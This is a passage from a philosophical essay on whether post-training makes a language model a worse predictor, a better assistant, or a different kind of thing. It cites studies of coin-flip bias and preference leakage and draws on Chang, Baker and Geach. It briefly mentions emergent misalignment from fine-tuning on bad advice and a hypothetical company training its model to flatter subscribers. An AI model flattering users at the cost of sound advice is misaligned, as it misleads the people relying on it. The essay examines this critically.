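*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) repeated the test on 13 pairs of base and fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model was tested on 400 messages that combined ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones, balancing the order of the tasks and the side of the coin. The base models gave the two results nearly equal probability, apart from a mild bias in the largest Qwen. After fine-tuning, the average probability of the harmless result was about 54 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 79 percent for Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B. The bias mostly grew with model size, but not steadily, and one small Gemma model slightly favored the harmful result.

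Nguyen argues that if post-training had simply taught the models something about users, it would more likely have had the opposite effect, because safety training contains many harmful requests. Emergent misalignment provides a better test. Nguyen took models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, always in reply to ordinary requests. The average for the harmless result fell from 54 percent to about 42 percent in Llama models trained on finance or sports, and from 81 to about 55 percent in the corresponding Qwen 2.5 14B models. Changing the Assistant's character therefore changed the predictions about users, although the training contained no new evidence about them.

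*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar bias in the assistant's own turn. When asked to choose at random between two leisure activities, GPT-5.5 tended to pick the one it had rated higher. The correlation between ratings and choices was 0.82, but fell to 0.14 when the model could use a coin-flipping tool. The bias makes GPT-5.5 a worse assistant for someone who wants a random choice. But it is consistent with conditioning, because a predictor of a character with preferences should predict biased choices.

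Nguyen leaves two explanations open. Either the Assistant is still a character whose preferences affect the network's model of the user, or post-training has biased the predictor itself, so that the predictor and the Assistant can no longer be separated. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence against one version of the second explanation, in which the Assistant's preferences underlie every character. The researchers trained simple formulas, called probes, to read one character's preferences from a network's internal activity, and then applied them to other characters. The probes' errors leaned towards the character they were trained on, not towards the Assistant. But this evidence concerns internal activity, while the coin-flip test measures token probabilities.

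Post-training does not always make a model favor one side of a user's coin. Nguyen followed two lines of 32-billion-parameter Olmo models through imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the line trained for conversation, the average for the harmless result stayed near the base model's 55 percent after imitation and rose to about 70 percent after DPO. In the line trained for reasoning, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data, which ranked chat replies in the conversational line and the quality of reasoning in the other. This explanation is uncertain because the lines also differ in other ways.

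## Loss, gain or change of kind

People who accept every measurement, including those of biased coin flips, can still disagree about whether post-training damaged the network, improved it or turned it into something else. Each position depends on at least one premise that no measurement can confirm.

### Why it might be a loss

The argument for a loss starts from the network's origin:

1. The network is by origin a text predictor, because pretraining shaped its parameters to predict text.
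2. We should judge a thing as the kind of thing it is.
3. After post-training, the network predicts text less accurately.
4. So post-training made the network worse.

The evidence for the third premise is good, at least for ordinary text. The argument is weakest where it moves from what the network is by origin to what it is now. Suppose a family converts a barn into a house. The building now holds less hay, and its new floors make it useless for cattle. It is a barn by origin, but few people would say that the builders damaged it. Origin is only one way to classify an artefact, and the example of the decorator's chisel showed that the same object can be classified differently by its history, use and intended purpose.

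A defender can reply that the building has stopped working as a barn, whereas an assistant still produces every word of every reply by computing probabilities for the next token, with the same architecture as before. This is a good reason to think the predictor standard still applies, but it doesn't show that this standard matters more than others. A translator who does all their work by typing, and who now types more slowly but translates better, is a worse typist but not worse overall. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that the network is worse as a predictor.

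A developer who fine-tunes a model can keep the original parameters, so "loss" can also mislead by suggesting that something is gone. Anyone can still download the base version of Olmo 3, for example. The word fits better when a company releases only the assistant, as with Qwen 3 32B, because outsiders then have no access to the base model, which is the better text predictor. Even then, they lack access because of the company's decision about what to publish rather than the fine-tuning.

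### Why it might be a gain

The opposite argument starts from the purpose of the people who made the network:

1. We should judge a made thing by the purpose its makers had for it.
2. Developers pretrain a network in order to make an assistant, and prediction is only a means to that end.
3. After post-training, the network serves this purpose better.
4. So post-training made the network better.

On this view, higher perplexity doesn't count against fine-tuning, because the purpose of fine-tuning is to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

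The comparison with bread fails where people using the assistant still need qualities the predictor had. Nobody needs to knead a loaf after it is baked, but someone who asks for advice needs to know how sure the assistant is, and a novelist who asks for sixteen plots needs them to differ. A defender of fine-tuning can accept this and still claim an overall gain, since OpenAI's raters preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's.

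The first premise is harder to defend. Makers often have several purposes, and some don't serve the product's users. Suppose a company wants above all to keep its subscribers, and flattery keeps them. By the first premise, training the model to flatter people would be an improvement, even if its advice got worse.

If the only purpose that counts is that of an assistant, which is to serve the people who ask, then a model that flatters them doesn't count as a good assistant. This standard comes from what an assistant is for, whatever the company intended, so meeting it shows only that the network is better as an assistant. It doesn't show that being a good assistant matters more than being a good predictor.

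### Why it might be a change of kind

A third position denies that the two versions can be ranked at all:

1. Post-training turns a text predictor into a different kind of thing, an assistant.
2. One thing can be better than another only as a member of some kind to which both belong.
3. No kind that sets a standard includes both text predictors and assistants.
4. So the network after post-training is neither better nor worse than the network before it.

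The second premise is close to what Geach and Thomson said about "good". If the argument works, it is a mistake to criticize an assistant for its perplexity, because that judges it by the standard for a different kind of thing.

In the biblical image, people beat their swords into ploughshares, the cutting blades of ploughs. Geach thought that "thing" is too empty a word to set a standard of goodness or to tell us whether we are looking at the same thing as yesterday. We therefore need a more specific noun to say whether the smith's work left the same thing behind. The ploughshare is the same piece of iron, but it is not the same sword, because it is no longer a sword.

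A fine-tuned network largely keeps its old abilities. The largest Llama 2 chat model, for example, correctly guessed the missing last word of a passage about 98 percent as often as its base model did.

Enough damage could still change a network's kind. The philosopher Baker makes a similar point about hearts in *The Varieties of Normativity*. A heart attack does not turn a heart into something else, but if enough of its parts fail, only a mass of tissue remains where a heart should be. If developers trained a network until it gave almost all its probability to the same apology after every text, it would still output a distribution over tokens, but it would be useless for prediction. No sharp line separates such a network from a merely bad predictor, but present-day assistants are far from this extreme.

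### What a removable adapter shows

The change-of-kind argument has more trouble with adapters, the small sets of added parameters that Binz and colleagues used to make Centaur. Much of a network consists of large tables of numbers. A low-rank adapter leaves such a table, $W$, as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they contain 131,072, or about 0.2 percent as many. A program can either store $W$ unchanged and apply $BA$ while the network is running, or add $BA$ to $W$ once and store the result, $W'$. Apart from rounding, both methods give the same output for every input.

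Suppose someone makes an assistant with such an adapter. If fine-tuning changes the network's kind, a user can change that kind back and forth within seconds by switching the adapter on and off, although no number in $W$ changes. One could answer that $W$ keeps its kind and that $W$ and the adapter together form a new thing. But a truck with a snowplough bolted to the front is still a truck, and we can sensibly say that it drives worse with the blade on.

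The stored $W'$ also behaves exactly like $W$ with the adapter attached, so the two must score the same on every test of performance, whether of text prediction or question answering. An account of kinds based on history might still separate them, since only the version with the adapter contains an untouched base model. But where the architecture stays the same, any fine-tuned network can be treated as a base model plus an adjustment, by subtracting the old parameters from the new ones, so whether the base model "survives" fine-tuning depends mostly on which files the developer keeps.

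So the network seems to remain a predictor as it gradually becomes an assistant, much as a parent who takes up farming is still a parent. It does not quite belong to both kinds throughout, because a network with random parameters cannot fill the role of an assistant. A base model can do so in a rudimentary way with the right prompt, and post-training makes it much more reliable.

Almost anything can be scored as a predictor. We could treat a grandmaster's moves as forecasts of what an average club player would do. The grandmaster would score badly, but the score would not measure how well the grandmaster plays, because the grandmaster was choosing moves, not forecasting them. G. and Lindsey's idea that a fine-tuned model enacts a character suggests that an assistant's replies are also choices rather than forecasts.

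This is a good reason not to treat every overconfident token in a reply as a mistake. It doesn't apply to a newspaper article, because the network isn't choosing what the journalist wrote. It also doesn't save the argument's third premise. Two things can be compared if they share just one kind. Even if a fine-tuned network were no longer a predictor at all, people could still compare it with its base model as an assistant, as OpenAI's raters did with InstructGPT and GPT-3.

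### A verdict for each standard

A fourth answer keeps what is right in the arguments for loss and gain. Post-training made the network a worse predictor and a better assistant, and there is no further fact about whether it got better overall. Whether people call the change a loss or a gain depends only on whether they care about prediction or help.

Most of this seems right, but "only our interest has shifted" conflates two changes. Fine-tuning alters the network, and its perplexity on a fixed set of articles goes up no matter what anyone cares about. Interest can also shift while the network stays the same. GPT-3 had the same parameters for a writer who wanted a page continued as for a customer who wanted the moon landing explained to a six-year-old, but only the customer had reason to complain. The two changes are easy to confuse because they happened at about the same time in the history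 of assistants. Our interest explains which effect of fine-tuning we mention first, but not the effects themselves.

The fourth answer also assumes that no single standard ranks the two versions overall. That assumption needs an argument, because people often compare things that are good in different ways, such as two candidates for a job.

### Looking for one consideration that covers both

In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that $x$ can be better than $y$ only with respect to some value $V$, which she calls the covering value. Similarly, one rod can be greater than another in length, mass or conductivity, but not simply greater. The covering value can be a quality such as efficiency, kindness or beauty rather than a kind of thing such as "predictor", which makes it easier to find one that covers both a base model and an assistant.

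But the value must apply to both things. Fried eggs and the number nine cannot be ranked by how beautiful they sound, because that value applies to neither. Chang calls such pairs "noncomparable". She reserves "incomparable" for pairs where the value applies to both things but no relation such as "better" or "equally good" holds between them.

Both versions of a network can be judged by their usefulness, but the judgment means little until someone specifies what the network is to be useful for. Chang treats the phrase "all things considered" as a placeholder for whatever matters in a particular choice. It may stand for philosophical talent when a department is hiring and for something quite different when a diner is choosing a dessert. "Useful" works in much the same way, so the version that is more useful to one user may be less useful to another.

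Knowledge looks like a more promising basis for comparison. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so by that measure its knowledge stayed about the same. But predicting how often people will get a price calculation wrong also takes knowledge, which exam questions do not test, and it is unclear how much that knowledge should count.

In Chang's account of how values are built, philosophical talent includes originality, clarity and a sense of history, and originality counts for more than history. If history counted for more, we would be talking about a different value. Similarly, if two people give very different relative weights to facts about the world and facts about how people write, they are using the word "knowledge" for two different covering values.

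An overall score has the same problem. Suppose a base model scores 90 for prediction and 20 for helpfulness, while the assistant made from it scores 70 and 80. If prediction has weight $w$ and helpfulness has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{base}=90w+20(1-w),\qquad \text{assistant}=70w+80(1-w)$$

The base model wins when $w$ is above 0.75, and the assistant wins when it is below. Unlike the four scores, $w$ can't be measured. Someone has to choose it, and with these scores that choice determines the winner.

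A base model that gives a false forum reply a probability of 0.7 is not lying, because it isn't telling anyone that the reply is true. If only something that makes assertions can be honest or dishonest, the base model and the assistant can't be compared on honesty. Calibration is the part of honesty that applies to both, and the base model is usually better calibrated. This comparison is narrow, though, because an assistant with excellent calibration could still mislead people by leaving things out.

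Some covering values have no name. Chang suggests detecting them by comparing a notable example of one value with a trivial example of another. Suppose you can either spare yourself a small inconvenience or spare a stranger severe physical and emotional trauma. Helping the stranger is better, given both your own interests and morality. So, she argues, some value must include both, even if nobody has a word for it.

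If one network predicts text far better than another and is only very slightly less helpful, many people would probably call it better overall. This suggests that prediction and helpfulness can be combined into a single value. But they may be picturing an owner who needs both a text predictor and an assistant. If the network will only ever answer patients' questions, its better predictions of newspaper articles don't matter, and being even slightly less helpful makes it worse than the other.

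Chang also describes a case in which the test yields no value. If only literary and sartorial merit count, it makes no sense to say that *War and Peace* is better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms. So someone choosing between a handsome copy of *Pride and Prejudice* and a chiffon scarf for a friend's birthday has misunderstood the choice if they ask which is intrinsically better. The right choice may depend on the friend's taste. "Which is better, the base model or the assistant?" seems to be the same kind of question when nobody has said who will use the network or what for.

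Even when the use is specified, there may be no winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinetist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, which isn't obvious.

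A company that needs one network both to forecast survey results and to answer customers could face a similar choice between two networks. Chang would say the two may be "on a par", which is different from being equally good. Other philosophers think it is merely vague which option is better. On either view, the same consideration applies to both networks, so the difficulty does not come from their being different kinds of thing.

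### A scientist and a patient

A behavioural scientist who wants to predict how participants will respond in a planned experiment needs a forecast that includes their mistakes. If most people would wrongly say that the jacket is back to its old price, a model that gives the right price does not predict their answers.

A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. If people on a forum often reply that they have taken both without trouble, a language model that accurately continued the forum page could give the same reply, and the patient could end up in hospital after following it.

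The fourth answer easily explains how the scientist and the patient can praise different networks without disagreeing. The scientist needs a good predictor, and the patient needs a good assistant.

A scientist's needs determine how to judge a model, but not which model is best. A scientist who always used the base model, assuming it predicts people best, would sometimes be wrong, because post-trained models predict people better in some settings, such as games played only once. For some experiments, a model like Centaur may be better than either.

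The patient's standard depends on what the patient needs, which may differ from what the patient wants. Someone with a bad headache may hope to hear "yes" and would rate that reply highly, but the reply that serves them warns of the danger and is clear about any doubt. Talk of "our interest" can therefore make the standard sound more arbitrary than it is, because once we know that the patient needs to avoid bleeding, which of the two replies is better doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

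Suppose a clinic gives its patients the base model because it is cheaper and has lower perplexity, and the patients complain that the clinic used the wrong standard. A manager could reply that the base model is better by one standard and worse by another, which is true but doesn't address the complaint. The fourth answer, as it stands, gives the patients no basis for that complaint.

### What a standard can and cannot settle

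Baker's distinction between formal and authoritative norms helps explain what is missing. Formal norms include any standard that something can meet or fall short of, such as the rules of chess, club rules, etiquette and the criteria of a beauty pageant. A person can deliberately ignore a formal norm without making any mistake. Authoritative norms really tell people what to do, and the usual candidates are morality, prudence and the requirements of reason. Baker admits that "really" points to the difference without defining it.

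Formal norms apply even to people who don't care about them. A bishop moves diagonally even if the player is bored, and insulting a host is rude even if the guest has no interest in manners. But the fact that a rule applies doesn't by itself give the bored player a reason to keep playing.

The predictor standard is formal in this sense. A network with a perplexity of 30 does worse by that standard than one with a perplexity of 20 on the same text, but that alone gives nobody a reason to use or repair either one. The word "ought" doesn't add authority, because its meaning depends on context, as McPherson and Plunkett (2024) point out. By the predictor standard, a network ought to give the forum's wrong reply a probability of 0.7, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to show that reply to a patient.

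Using moral words such as "honesty" and "harm" doesn't make the assistant standard authoritative. A company could require its assistant to praise the company's products and call this loyalty, but a reply would be loyal in that sense merely by following the rule. If an assistant's honesty matters, it is because of what false answers do to people or what people owe each other, not because a specification lists it.

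Baker finds weak the argument that anyone who makes an assistant has already accepted the assistant standard, as anyone who plays chess has accepted its rules. People can decline to play chess, and those who play are committed only to following the rules closely enough for the game to count as chess, which allows occasional cheating. Likewise, a developer would be committed only to making a product that counts as an assistant, which even a mediocre product can do.

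Geach thought that because nobody can avoid acting, calling something a good or bad human act bears on everyone's choices, whatever else they want. He added that making a chess move is a human act, but a good chess move need not be a good human act. Similarly, even if engineers fine-tune a model well, it is still an open question whether the company should have made that assistant or the clinic should have used it.

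None of the verdicts on networks depends on such questions, so even someone who thinks there are no moral facts can accept them all. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* (Berker, 2019) describes moral nihilism as the view that moral goodness, rightness and virtue are no more real than witches. A moral nihilist can agree that perplexity rose, that the calibration error grew, that raters preferred the new answers and that fewer patients would bleed if they followed those answers. Only the term "harmless" needs care, because the nihilist has to read it as a claim about injuries and not about wrongs.

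J. L. Mackie is the best-known supposed nihilist. His *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) begins from the claim that there are no objective values. Berker argues that it is a misreading to call him a nihilist. He counts forty-six places where Mackie says that there are no objective values and none where Mackie says that there are no moral values. On his interpretation, Mackie thought that moral values exist but depend on people's concerns.

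Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, also thinks that Mackie accepted some moral claims as true. He reads Mackie as keeping the uses of moral language that don't presuppose objective values and dropping the rest. Ridge compares this with the word "luck". We can stop believing in a luck that helps a card player win the next hand and still call a player lucky after several good hands. If Berker and Ridge are right, Mackie could accept both the verdicts on networks and some moral criticism of the clinic.

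A more radical sceptic holds that no norm has authority, a possibility Baker takes seriously. There would still be rules of chess, etiquette and morality, and each would rank people's options in its own way. But none could outrank the others, because a claim that morality is more important than etiquette would also have to come from some standard. By the standard of etiquette, etiquette is presumably more important. Baker thinks we could live with this until we had to decide what to do. He finds it obvious both that we should then choose between standards arbitrarily and that we should not.

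The clinic faces a small version of this problem. It can't justify log loss or the assistant's specification as the test of medical advice by appealing to that same standard, so it needs reasons from outside both. Patients come to the clinic to get well, they have been led to rely on what they read there, and a wrong answer about bleeding could kill one of them. A nihilist running the clinic would not call these moral reasons, but could still choose the assistant out of care for the patients or fear of a lawsuit.

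The scientist also has reasons, since a forecast that left out people's mistakes could waste the money spent on the experiment. Other people may have no good reason. A fraudster, for example, also needs an accurate predictor of human choices to find the false message that will fool the most people. A base model might suit the fraudster better than any assistant, but its low log loss would not justify supplying it.
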